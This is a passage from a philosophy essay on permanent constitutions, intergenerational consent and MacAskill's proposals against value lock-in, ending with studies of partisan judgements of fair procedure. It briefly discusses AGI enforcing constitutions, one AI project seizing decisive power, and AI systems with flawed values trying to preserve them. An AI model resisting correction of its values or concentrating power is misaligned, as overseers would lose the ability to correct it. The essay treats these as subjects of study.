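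Jefferson used tables of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon to calculate how long a law could last. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, so after about nineteen years most of the people who could have agreed to a law are gone. He concluded that every constitution and law expires at that point, and that to enforce one for longer is "an act of force and not of right". By this rule, a constitution meant to last a million years would need more than 52,000 renewals.

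Jefferson also considered the reply that later people are free enough if they can repeal a law. He answered that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way. The imagined constitution does not even allow repeal.

### Madison's reply

In February 1790, Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. They also inherit the improvements made by the dead, which come with obligations. If a country borrows to repel an invader, for example, people not yet born will benefit from the victory. Madison thought it fair for them to help repay the loan, provided that their debts did not exceed what their predecessors had advanced to them.

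The founders of the decent constitution could use this argument to defend it. A child born into a world without slavery inherits an improvement at least as valuable as a harbour or a drained marsh, and in return must accept some laws she did not choose. The constitution that enslaves later people fails Madison's condition because it burdens them for the founders' benefit. His condition therefore distinguishes the two constitutions, which neither way of counting consent does.

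But it does so by comparing benefits with burdens, which is a judgement about content. Founders who believed that one strict faith was the greatest gift anyone could receive would conclude that their descendants owed them a great deal. Permanence also needs its own justification. Later people would enjoy most of the same benefits under a constitution they could amend, so the founders have to show that the extra security is worth the loss of any power to correct mistakes.

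Madison's second argument was about consent. He thought the minority has to obey the majority only because people once agreed unanimously to majority rule, since nature doesn't require it. People who come of age later have never expressly agreed to this. Unless their silence counts as consent, majority votes don't bind them, and society would have to get their express consent or pass every law again unanimously. Madison therefore accepted the usual doctrine that people tacitly assent to established laws unless they positively dissent.

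Jefferson's scheme would have each generation renew its laws by majority vote every nineteen years. Agmon argues in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* that the scheme fails by its own standard of consent, because some people never agreed to be bound by the majority and others reach voting age just after a vote. A woman who comes of age the day after a renewal would live for almost nineteen years under laws she had no chance to vote on.

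Tacit assent is less useful to the founders of an unchangeable constitution. If a chairman asks a meeting for objections and nobody speaks, he can reasonably conclude that everyone agrees, because an objection would have made a difference. Under the imagined constitution, an objection makes no difference, so people may keep quiet because they see no point in speaking. If a citizen born three centuries later says she rejects the constitution, we cannot assume her assent under Madison's doctrine, yet the machines will enforce it against her anyway. She also has nowhere to go. Locke, as *Secure the Blessing of Liberty to Our Posterity* quotes him, held that a father cannot give away his son's liberty, but that anyone who enjoys property in a country tacitly consents to its laws while he enjoys it. Unlike her, the son could give up the property and leave.

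Madison admitted that tacit assent was a dangerous doctrine, and he did not claim to have refuted Jefferson. But he thought wise institutions could limit the danger more easily than they could cope with laws that kept expiring. He also hoped legislators would remember Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation".

### Mill and Nozick on selling oneself into slavery

This argument about later generations wouldn't apply if there weren't any. MacAskill thinks that technology developed with the help of AGI might let people live indefinitely. If the founders were immortal and had no children, they would bind only themselves, and it would be much less obvious that they did anything wrong by giving up the power to change their constitution.

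Mill discussed a similar choice in *On Liberty* (1859). He agreed with the law in England and most comparable countries, which treated a contract to become a slave as void. Society generally leaves people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty. A man's choice is also evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up every later choice. He can no longer leave, so his staying is not evidence that he finds slavery bearable. Mill concluded that a principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". He thought this reasoning applied well beyond slavery, and that almost all agreements, apart from those about money, should leave people some liberty to back out.

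Nozick disagreed. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, he believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, or bind himself never to do so. His ideal society was a framework within which people could join, leave or found communities of very different kinds. He asked whether this framework should be permanently voluntary, and answered that it should, since this fixes very little about how anyone lives. Individuals could still contract out of their own freedom, but "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another." If everybody contracted out, the framework would start to operate again when the next generation came of age. So even Nozick, who allowed people to sell themselves, would not let the mortal founders bind their children, though he would presumably have let the immortal founders bind themselves.

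Philmore (1982), in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery*, followed Nozick's view to its conclusion. The economist David Ellerman wrote the essay ironically under that pseudonym, but it is a useful survey of how hard it is to object to a freely made slavery contract. Montesquieu and the English jurist William Blackstone had argued that a man cannot sell himself, because his master would immediately own whatever he was paid. Philmore replies that the slave is paid with a lifetime of food, clothing and shelter. Blackstone himself had accepted that a master might have a right to someone's perpetual service, which he compared to an apprentice's seven years. *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) argues similarly, but without irony, that people can waive their right not to be enslaved.

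Philmore also suggests that a slave could break the contract by paying damages, as people do with other contracts. This makes the arrangement easier to defend, but only because it restores some of the freedom to leave that Mill worried the slave would lose. The immortal founders would have no similar way to leave their constitution.

Philmore says that liberals who run out of arguments fall back on "procedural fussing" about the quality of the consent. Such concerns can be justified. In 1858, North Carolina's legislature passed a bill that allowed Emily Hooper, a Black woman and a citizen of Liberia, to return to slavery under her former owner in Chapel Hill. The bill described this as voluntary. Anyone who takes the process test seriously would want to know what other ways she had of living in North Carolina and whether anybody had pressured her. But someone with plenty of money and good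 advice could also sign a slavery contract, and questions about consent would not rule it out.

### Does Mill's limit protect the process?

Mill's limit looks like part of a process test if its purpose is to keep people able to choose. Gerald Dworkin read it this way, writing in a passage Sneddon quotes that the main reason to refuse such a contract is to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices.

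Other readers think Mill relied on an ideal of how to live. *Autonomy, slavery, and Mill's critique of paternalism* (Fuchs, 2001) reports that critics have accused him of abandoning utilitarianism for the view that personal autonomy is the greatest good in itself. They also ask how he could want the state to be neutral between ways of life and still condemn the life of a servile wife. *J. S. Mill on Coolie Labour and Voluntary Slavery* (Schwan, 2013) cites letters in which Mill also objected to voluntary "coolie" contracts, under which labourers, many of them from India and China, usually bound themselves for a fixed number of years. If he considered these a form of slavery, permanence cannot have been his whole objection to voluntary slavery.

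Nozick's two contracts help show what kind of limit this is. One man sells himself into slavery, and another binds himself never to do so. Both permanently give up an option. If Mill wanted only to keep every option open, he would have to object to both contracts, but he would surely have allowed the second. The difference seems to be that the slave gives up nearly all his later choices, while the other man gives up one and protects the rest. But this explanation depends on a view about which choices matter. A monk who vows lifelong obedience also gives up a great many choices, and may believe he has kept the only important one.

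Mill's limit is therefore a rule about content that protects a process. In Knutzen's terms, it is a direct constraint, because it rules out a particular choice. It would let the immortal founders guarantee free speech and the vote for ever, but not make one man their permanent ruler, even if they all adored him. Many people would accept both results. Those who think obedience is better than choice would not, and they could fairly object that the rule is not neutral.

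MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, which might also let them make their own views permanent. A religious zealot might choose to be so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind, and a party loyalist might make his loyalty irrevocable. Social pressure could lead many others to give themselves an unshakeable horror of whatever their neighbours condemn. If they chose freely, Nozick's view gives no reason to stop them. But Kant thought that a person may put off enlightenment for a time and may never renounce it, even just for himself.

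### Beings designed to agree

The zealot at least chooses for himself. MacAskill thinks that most of the beings people create after AGI will probably be AI systems whose preferences their makers can choose, and that parents may also be able to choose their children's preferences. The founders of a permanent constitution could then make sure that everyone who came later would agree to it.

Any permanent constitution fails under a rule requiring everyone's consent, unless the founders design the other 100 trillion people to say yes.

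| Whose consent the test requires | Decent constitution | Constitution that enslaves everyone born later |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive at the signing | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone the constitution will ever bind | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone it will ever bind, when the founders design their successors | Passes | Passes |

Consent is normally evidence that terms are good, because people could have refused and would have been more likely to refuse worse terms. But successors designed to approve of whatever they are born into would be certain to approve of either constitution, so their approval doesn't make it any more likely that theirs is the decent one.

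Consent also gives permission, as when a patient's signature makes it acceptable for a surgeon to operate on her. But if the surgeon had designed the patient to sign, he would in effect be giving permission to himself. The designed citizens may be sincerely happy, which matters to anyone who judges a life by how it feels, but their happiness does not show that the founders had any right to make them that way.

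The natural fix, ignoring consent that somebody has engineered, might also discount the agreement of someone whose parents raised them to hate slavery, because nobody consents to their first values.

One difference is that parents often fail to pass on their views. MacAskill recalls the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way, and that it may depend on each generation growing up without too much pressure to adopt its elders' morality. Designers who could reliably pass on their own views would end this process, even in a society with no dictator.

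However, teaching can fail more or less often. Mill thought that a general state education moulds people to be alike, and that it becomes a "despotism over the mind" in proportion to its success. By this standard, a school that turns nine in ten pupils into loyal citizens is worse than one that does so with six in ten, but no particular success rate separates teaching from design.

Another difference is that parents bring up children in many different ways, whereas a single regime might design everybody. Mill wanted state schools, if there were any, to be one experiment among many. The state would examine every child, but on disputed subjects such as religion it would ask only what various churches believe, not whether they are right. Nozick made a similar suggestion about genes. Biologists worried about who would decide what sort of people there should be, and he proposed a "genetic supermarket"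 in which parents would place their own orders within certain moral limits. This would keep one group of founders from designing everyone, but parents who share the morality of their time might all order it for their children, and each child would still be designed by somebody.

If parents could ensure that their son would never enjoy cruelty, many would do it, and he would later be glad they had. A regime that ensures its citizens will never object to it can also expect their thanks. The son could still disagree with his parents about almost everything else, but he would become less free to do so as they chose more of his traits. If they chose so many that he could not disagree with them about anything, anyone who still preferred their choice to the regime's would have to argue that they had given him better values.

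## William MacAskill's proposal to keep the world's values open to revision

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposed that humanity avoid fixing any final values and instead secure the conditions in which people can keep improving the values they have. He thinks nobody alive today should trust their own values enough to make them permanent.

MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. His main example is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when several philosophies competed. Confucians taught self-improvement and obedience to parents and rulers, Legalists wanted harsh punishments and a strong state, and Mohists wanted people to care about others as much as themselves. In 221 BC the Qin, who leaned towards Legalism, conquered the country and suppressed the other schools. Their dynasty fell fifteen years later, and Confucianism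 eventually became the official outlook for most of the next two thousand years. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similar period, and that advanced AI could end it permanently.

### Free speech, migration and experiments

MacAskill's ideal is a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good life is. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars.

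MacAskill doesn't expect ordinary competition between cultures to lead to the best values. A society may spread because its people have more children or its economy grows faster, and neither makes it morally better. He wants values to spread through reason, empathy and persuasion, which is why he considers free speech crucial. He also favours fairly free migration, so that people can leave societies they dislike. He wants international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

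He also suggests charter cities, which are self-governing and have their own laws. A Happier World, a group that makes videos about the book, says that Marxists, environmentalists and anarchists could each try one. The model is Shenzhen, where China allowed more liberal economic policies from 1979. Average incomes there grew two-hundredfold in forty years, and the rest of the country copied some of the reforms.

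Shenzhen was an easy experiment to judge because nearly everyone wanted higher incomes. An experiment in values has no such agreed measure, and counting migrants would favour whatever migrants want. If a monastic city stayed poor and lost half its young people to a neighbouring anarchist city, an economist might call it a failure, while the remaining monks might think it had kept its purpose.

*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill gives a further reason for preventing lock-in. If everyone could be sure that nobody would lock in their values, rival groups would have less reason to race to build AGI, neglect safety or start a war to stay ahead. This argument doesn't depend on any view about which values are best.

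### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill acknowledges that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. He expects that if people simply let cultures compete, the ideologies that build the greatest military power and try to eliminate their rivals will suppress all the others. A free-speech law would be unlikely to survive for a thousand years if any angry majority could repeal it.

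A Happier World calls this "a paradox we're happy to live with". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment* treats it as more of a problem, because anyone who wants to preserve people's ability to make meaningful choices has to decide which choices are meaningful. The post compares this to the paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society must refuse to tolerate intolerance.

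The paradox isn't a contradiction, because rules for changing values differ from the values themselves. A chess club can fix its rules permanently without deciding who wins. But this distinction does little to satisfy someone who objects to the rules for changing values.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a more precise version of the same idea, in which institutions resist every influence except a few endorsed ones. For example, an AGI might enforce a constitution, accepting any amendment that two-thirds of citizens approve after a year of free debate and blocking coups, bribery and mass manipulation. The society's values could then change a great deal over the centuries, but only through channels that the founders had approved.

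The founders would have to decide whether voters could change the list of channels. Voters could use that power to end voting, but without it the list itself would be locked in. The AGI would also need a rule for telling persuasion from manipulation, and people would dispute that rule. A devout founder might want to add revelation to the list or replace the vote with it.

### Temporary laws and "viatopia"

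MacAskill has since made the proposal more practical in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series. He suggests, quoting Jefferson in support, that major new laws and institutions should lapse, perhaps after twenty years, unless people reauthorise them. Because an AI-driven society might change very quickly, he adds that a law could instead expire after the society's computers had done a certain amount of computation.

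MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent for temporary agreements. Negotiations to replace Intelsat's temporary agreements with permanent ones started after five years, and the permanent ones took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks similar terms would suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

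Expiry dates ease the paradox because even the institutions that protect openness need not be permanent. But a law protecting dissidents could come up for renewal during a panic, and its opponents would only have to block renewal to end it. Intelsat's members soon replaced their interim agreements with permanent ones, so the example supports postponing a decision more than it supports never making one.

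MacAskill judges procedures mainly by their results. He criticises elections in which each voter names a single candidate, because they collect little information about what voters want. He thinks researchers have found far better methods. Changing a voting method changes who holds power, so he thinks the methods people choose early on may last.

MacAskill makes a similar argument about the values that developers give to AI. He thinks it is easier to give a system a good enough method of moral reflection than good enough moral values. A slightly mistaken method may correct itself, whereas a system with slightly mistaken values will probably try to preserve them. He doubts that companies will build systems that revise their own moral views, because companies want predictable products that avoid controversy. His argument works only if the mistake is outside the part of the method that detects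 mistakes, which was not true of JoJo, the tyrant's son.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill says he wants people to aim for what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares a society with this aim to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows that a good education will help. He rejects utopianism, which aims at a particular perfect society, because each generation's perfect society has appalled later ones. He also thinks Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which solves urgent problems one at a time, won't be enough when superintelligence creates many huge problems at once.

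Rawls used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and organising debate so that better arguments win over time. He also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, which raises the lock-in paradox again.

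Not every society would want all of MacAskill's primary goods. The Amish parents in *Yoder* might have accepted peace and safety but would probably have had doubts about material abundance and ever more powerful technology. MacAskill presents the list as provisional, but it is already more useful to people who want to explore new ways of living than to people who want to keep the one they have.

Most of these conditions concern procedure, but MacAskill defines viatopia by the outcome it leads to. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Will MacAskill*, he said people should spend a lot of time working out "what's actually morally right". In Rawls's terms, he regards debate as a trial that may reach the wrong verdict, not as a series of fair bets, where any result is fair. If humanity debated freely for a thousand years and then chose to ban science and philosophy, he would presumably think the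 long reflection had failed.

### Is revisability a process test?

Suppose two countries hold equally open debates and adopt the same charter of rights, but only one allows amendments, so only that country can correct a mistake in its charter. The process test can't distinguish the two charters because people chose both in the same way, and the content test can hardly distinguish them because the rights are identical.

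Values can also fail the process test and still be open to revision. A general might seize power, impose a charter and then hold free elections in which voters could amend any part of it. His charter would fail the process test because of the coup.

Revisability is a third property, separate from process and content, but people can care about it for different reasons. They may think that everyone who lives under a set of values should have a say in them, which extends the process test into the future. They may think that open societies eventually find better values, which makes revisability a means to good content. Or they may think that openness is itself a good way to live, which makes it part of the content.

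Someone who wants openness only as a way of correcting errors has no reason to keep it once they are certain that their values are right, but someone who thinks everyone should have a say has a reason to keep it even when they are certain.

MacAskill mostly wants to correct errors, and so do Barrett and Schmidt (2022). Their *Longtermist Political Philosophy* is a survey of how concern for the very long-term future bears on politics. One approach they describe is to make institutions "better at getting better" by helping them experiment and learn. They note that some philosophers think democracies do this well because they are good at gathering feedback.

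Barrett and Schmidt also explain why a defence based only on results is fragile. Many people accept that a large enough emergency can justify overriding ordinary rights and procedures. If trillions of future lives depend on a decision, somebody can argue that its consequences matter more than democracy or legitimacy. A government sure it had found the right values could use this argument to end debate. Barrett and Schmidt reply that a permanent state of emergency should alarm anyone who cares about the long-term future, because it invites abuse of power and bad lock-in. The warning is sensible, but a government that trusted its own judgement would believe it was the exception.

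Their survey also includes a reason of the other kind, from the philosopher Ludvig Beckman. He argues that present governments don't rule over future people, because future people can repeal any law they inherit. If he is right, this defence of present lawmaking would not cover a law that nobody could ever repeal, even a good one.

Two recent papers apply to superintelligence the idea that everyone should have a say. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine an AI that could predict every human response to its decisions. They argue that even its technically correct decisions would lack legitimacy if the people affected had no way to contest them, supply information or demand reasons. They treat this as a requirement that any acceptable solution must meet, rather than a preference to weigh against efficiency.

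But they describe these as limits that "open societies" impose, which gives a closed society no reason to adopt them. Their more general reason for seeking legitimacy is that people who reject an arrangement will resist it or withdraw until it stops working. That might persuade a ruler with no interest in liberalism, unless the ruler could design subjects who never resisted.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a further difficulty. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. Even if a governing superintelligence treated its citizens as equals, they might be unable to tell. A right of repeal would also be worth less to them. For example, voters might be free to abolish a tax system that no human understood, but they could not judge whether its replacement was an improvement.

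### Readers who see liberalism in the proposal

In his review of the book for the libertarian magazine Reason, titled *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Ronald Bailey points out that the great recent gains in health, wealth and morals came only after the rise of free speech, free markets, property rights, religious tolerance and the rule of law. He especially likes one of the good futures MacAskill imagines, in which people never agree on a single vision but trade and compromise until everyone gets most of what they want. Bailey thinks this should appeal to supporters of limited government, though they may be less receptive to an international authority that could limit a country's population.

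MacAskill would probably accept part of this description. In the podcast interview, he counted liberalism, democracy, feminism and the abolition of slavery among the huge gains that humanity could have missed. But he also said that people should not lock in their current Western values. He said that if the Nazis had won the war, people today might be congratulating themselves on their moral progress.

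His proposal therefore requires liberal institutions but not liberal conclusions. Free debate might lead people to adopt much stricter communities than most liberals would like, though the debate itself would still depend on free speech, movement between societies and the idea that arguments should decide the outcome. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, observes that openness and flexibility are themselves values, and often controversial ones. He thinks future generations may come to regret the open society, but he still considers it the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. That defence relies on autonomy, which critics of neutral procedure also call a liberal value.

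MacAskill wants a plurality of values to survive, but the political philosopher Schliesser argues that a society that really accepts deep moral disagreement must also tolerate people who are closed-minded and unwilling to take moral risks. He starts from Chandran Kukathas's claim that people's basic interest is in not having to serve ends they find repugnant, rather than in choosing their own. Kukathas would accept a village that wanted only to be left alone. That village might do less well in a morally exploratory world, where its neighbours' arguments would reach its children and those neighbours might be experimenting with human enhancement.

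The example of Benjamin Lay, whom MacAskill admires, partly answers this criticism. Lay was an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery while others mocked him. In a passage that *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes, MacAskill says that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics". Lay was sure that slavery was wrong, and he was useful partly because he was so sure. An open society can thus contain people with closed minds, and even benefit from them, as long as none of them can silence the rest. The village could stay certain of its values as long as it didn't stop its children from hearing about other ways to live.

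### Who would protect openness?

Schliesser (2022) complains in an earlier post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to act as "humanity's legislators" without anyone's consent. This is harsh on a philosopher who has only written a book, since anybody may propose rules for the world. The complaint would be much stronger against a government or company that put the proposal into effect. Locking in a few institutions to keep the future open would still be a lock-in, and people would be entitled to ask who had agreed to it. If a well-meaning coalition imposed free speech on the whole world by force, that would fail the process test just as the general's charter does.

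Schliesser also finds too little in the book about the institutions that keep many values alive. The Hundred Schools flourished in the Warring States period, when no empire ruled China. He thinks anyone who values pluralism should study how to prevent empires, though he doesn't think pluralism requires constant war.

The economist Robin Hanson has a similar worry about the remedy. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) writes that values might stop changing if a single immortal power took over the world, or if competition gradually favoured whichever values spread best. He considers a takeover unlikely, partly because immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change. But he thinks that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to hold the world in a long reflection,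 could bring about the takeover MacAskill fears.

MacAskill's later essays take this danger more seriously. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he warns that AGI development led by a single country or project could create one extremely powerful entity. He suggests balancing power within a coalition of democracies, buying military AI from several suppliers, and requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. These measures would help, but someone would have to enforce each of them.

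The long reflection might need an especially strong guardian because it requires safety from catastrophe. Barrett and Schmidt cite Nick Bostrom's example of a technology that would let anyone with a chemistry degree make a pathogen able to wipe out humanity. Bostrom suggests that preventing this might require mass surveillance, perhaps with cameras tracking everyone's movements. People under that surveillance could in principle debate anything, but they would have to trust their watchers not to interfere.

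Hanson's alternative is also risky, because if nobody limits competition, an aggressive ideology may win and then end the competition. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than without it, while MacAskill expects unregulated competition to reward whoever suppresses rivals. Neither has strong evidence about a world with AGI.

### What a believer loses and gains

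Under MacAskill's proposal, a believer who is certain that her faith is the final truth may worship, preach and raise a family. She may also found a charter city with like-minded people. If she persuades her fellow citizens, her faith may shape their laws for as long as they support it.

However, she can never secure the truth permanently. Her grandchildren may hear every argument against it and leave the faith, and any law she passes may lapse or lose the next vote. If she believes that people who die in error are lost for ever, a long reflection of many centuries would mean the loss of an enormous number of souls. The compromise that Bailey likes can't satisfy her either if she most wants everyone to obey God. It would suit a believer whose faith governs only its own members much better.

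In return, she is protected from rival lock-ins. Suppose ten faiths, including hers, are equally likely to win a race to fix the world's values. She scores a world locked into her own faith at 1 and a world locked into any other at 0. The race is then worth 0.1 to her on average, so she should prefer an open world if she scores it above 0.1. She may well do so, since an open world would let her worship and preach.

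But if her church controls the leading AI project and has a 90 per cent chance of winning, she should prefer openness only if she scores it above 0.9. In ordinary politics, even a strong party has reason to protect dissent because it may lose the next election, but the winner of a permanent lock-in faces no more elections. Self-interest therefore gives believers a good reason to agree to openness while nobody knows who will win, but it gives a likely winner a reason to refuse.

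### Does moral uncertainty give everyone a reason for openness?

MacAskill would rather convince the believer that she might be wrong. People's values depend heavily on when and where they grew up, and confident people have often been mistaken. Barrett and Schmidt likewise argue that people who are uncertain about the right values should be careful not to lock any in and prefer freedom by default. Free societies are less likely to fix particular values and may offer better conditions for finding out which values are right.

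This is a good argument for people who already have doubts, including many religious people, but the believer has none. She may accept that she would have held other beliefs if she had been born elsewhere, and be grateful to God that she wasn't. MacAskill can reply that she ought to have doubts, since followers of rival faiths are equally sure for similar reasons. But that is a claim about how people should form their beliefs, and her faith may teach that revelation is a better guide than comparing herself with unbelievers.

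Even a believer with some doubt need not choose openness. Let *p* be how confident she is in her faith, and let *q* be the chance that a long free debate would end with people accepting the truth, whatever it is. If she cares only about people finally accepting the truth, she should prefer debate when

*q* > *p*

Someone who is 40 per cent sure of her view and thinks debate has a 70 per cent chance of success should choose debate, but someone who is 99 per cent sure should choose lock-in unless she considers debate almost infallible. The argument requires confidence in debate as well as uncertainty about one's own view.

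MacAskill himself is only moderately confident in debate. He said in the interview that good moral arguments influence what people believe but are unfortunately "a weak force". Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past or will in future. A long reflection might give arguments more influence than they have ever had, but nobody has tried one. The case for openness would also be stronger if people could recognise the truth once they had found it and lock it in then, but believers think they have already found it.

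### Does openness rule out less than its rivals?

Another reply, which doesn't require the believer to doubt anything, is that every arrangement rules something out, but openness rules out less than any lock-in would. A devout society can exist within an open world, whereas a permanent theocracy would leave no room for an open society. This seems right, and it is a good reason to call openness less partisan than a creed. But whether openness rules out less depends on what one counts.

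| What one counts | Openness rules out | Permanent rule by one faith rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Faiths that people may practise | None | Nine |
| Faiths that may shape the law while voters support them | None | Nine |
| Faiths that may rule for ever | Ten | Nine |

Openness does much better on the first two counts and slightly worse on the third. The first row slightly overstates how well it does, because people can't fully practise a faith that forbids its members to leave if everyone is free to leave.

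A defender of openness can say that leaving the followers of nine other faiths free is well worth losing one extra permanent regime. Most people would agree, because they care more about being able to live by their own faith than about whether any faith can rule forever. The believer could accept every number in the table and still object. She thinks nine of the ten faiths are errors, so ruling them out loses nothing of value, and openness rules out the only permanent regime worth having.

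Schliesser criticised MacAskill for offering no measure of how malleable a society is. A measure of how much an arrangement rules out would be even harder to find, since it would require weighting each lost possibility by how much it matters. Counting all ten faiths equally would be fair to their followers as citizens, but it would not be neutral about whether one of those faiths is true.

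## Experiments on whether people judge procedures evenly

A believer may reject the process test because it rules out the only permanent regime she wants. Other people accept the test but apply it mainly to their opponents, which is a different problem. A *partisan test* favours one side even when everyone applies it correctly. For example, a rule that only landowners may vote favours landowners. *Partisan use* means applying a test more strictly to one side than the other, as when a football fan who knows the offside rule notices only the visiting team's offences.

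Critics who charge that the process test assumes liberal values are calling it partisan. Psychologists and political scientists have studied whether people judge procedures in a partisan way, often by showing them the same procedure with different winners. Their results matter because the process test was supposed to help people who disagree about values. If people call a procedure fair whenever they like its result, they will disagree about procedures as well.

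### Murder trials in which the reader knows who did it

In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) asked whether people who are sure of the right verdict still care how a court reaches it. They use the term *moral mandate* for a strong moral view that a particular outcome is required. They first asked 61 American students what justice demands of a trial. The students agreed strongly that courts must convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but were neutral about letting some guilty people go free for lack of proof.

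Another 136 students each read one of twelve versions of a newspaper report about the murder of a young couple. In some versions, the defendant had bragged about the crime to friends. In others, somebody else had bragged about it, or people who knew the case disagreed about who was guilty. The detective either told a magistrate honestly that he could not vouch for his informer, or lied to get a search warrant. The trial judge excluded the evidence from the search if the detective had been honest but, unaware of the lie, let the jury hear it if he had lied. The jury then convicted or acquitted the defendant.

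Whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt explained 41 per cent of the variation in how fair the students thought the outcome was, while the procedure explained 3 per cent. The procedure seemed to matter more when guilt was unclear. In those cases, students rated the outcome an average of 1.04 after a proper procedure and −0.41 after an improper one, on a scale from −4 to +4, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

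In a further study, 123 students rated the fairness of a defendant's death. Either a court convicted him and the state executed him, or a victim's father shot him on his way into the courthouse. Students who knew he was guilty did not rate the shooting as significantly less fair than the execution. Students who were unsure of his guilt did, rating the execution 0.35 and the shooting −1.29.

This finding is less damning than it sounds. Rawls uses the criminal trial as his example of a procedure with an independent standard for the right result, and these readers knew the right result. They could reasonably call it unfair to convict an innocent man, even if the court had followed every proper procedure.

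The students' ratings of the procedure itself are better evidence of uneven judgement. The detective's conduct explained 17 per cent of the variation in those ratings, so the students noticed it. But whether the verdict was correct explained 14 per cent, even though the verdict could not change what the detective had done. Some of that effect may be reasonable too, since a wrong verdict can suggest that something else went wrong at the trial.

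A believer who is certain of her faith is in much the same position as a reader who knows who committed the murder. If she judges as these students did, she will care less about how a society settles its values when she is already sure what those values should be.

### The Elián González case

Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied a real dispute in which nobody could look up the right answer. It concerned Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose mother drowned when their boat capsized on the way to Florida. His father in Cuba wanted him back, and his relatives in Miami wanted to keep him. After months of negotiation, federal officials took him from the relatives' house by force before dawn, and several weeks later he returned to Cuba with his father.

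Skitka and Houston report that the researchers questioned a national random sample of Americans several weeks before the raid, immediately after it, and on the day Elián left for Cuba. The strength of people's moral conviction about how the case should end best predicted how fair they later thought the procedure was and whether they accepted the decision. Knowing how fair people had considered the authorities before the raid did not significantly improve the prediction.

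However, the raid was itself a new procedural step, so someone who had trusted the government while it negotiated could reasonably reconsider after it sent officers to seize a child. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their conclusions in a later reply to critics, *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*, but conceded that people's earlier views of a procedure's fairness sometimes predict their later ones, even when they have a moral stake in the outcome.

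*Moral Spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) lists other studies that found the same pattern in students' reactions to decisions by their university and in a national sample's reactions to a Supreme Court ruling on physician-assisted suicide in Oregon. But moral conviction does not always affect how people view procedures. Skitka (2002) found that whether people had a moral mandate on abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair they thought political institutions were, as long as those institutions posed no obvious threat to their position.

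### Voters and their own party's candidates

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested what people do when their own side breaks the rules. In 2018 they asked 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' party, policies and personal details varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from their own party should ignore unfavourable rulings from judges appointed by the other party.

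Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent, a loss of 11.7 points. The loss was only 3.5 points when candidates had the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see in real elections. In contests between the two parties, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when both candidates were democratic, and 54.8 per cent did when their own party's candidate was undemocratic. An undemocratic candidate therefore lost about 13 per cent of supporters from the candidate's own party, compared with about 34 per cent of supporters from the other party.

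A voter who stays loyal may have judged the procedure correctly and decided that taxes or immigration matter more. Graham and Svolik therefore separate loyalty from leniency. In simplified form, their model gives each candidate a score:

score = −(distance from the voter's preferred policies and party) − δ(1 − π)*M*

Here *M* is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise, and δ is how much the voter minds such a position. The discount π applies only to candidates from the voter's own party. It would be 0 for a fully principled voter and 1 for one who minds only the other party's violations. The estimate was 0.48, so respondents were about half as severe toward their own party's candidates, even after allowing for loyalty. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient.

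They also checked their results against a real election. In 2017, on the night before a special election for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, who went on to win, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so only those who voted on election day could respond. Graham and Svolik compared how the two groups' votes had shifted since 2016 and found that voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

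### Calling an undemocratic act democratic

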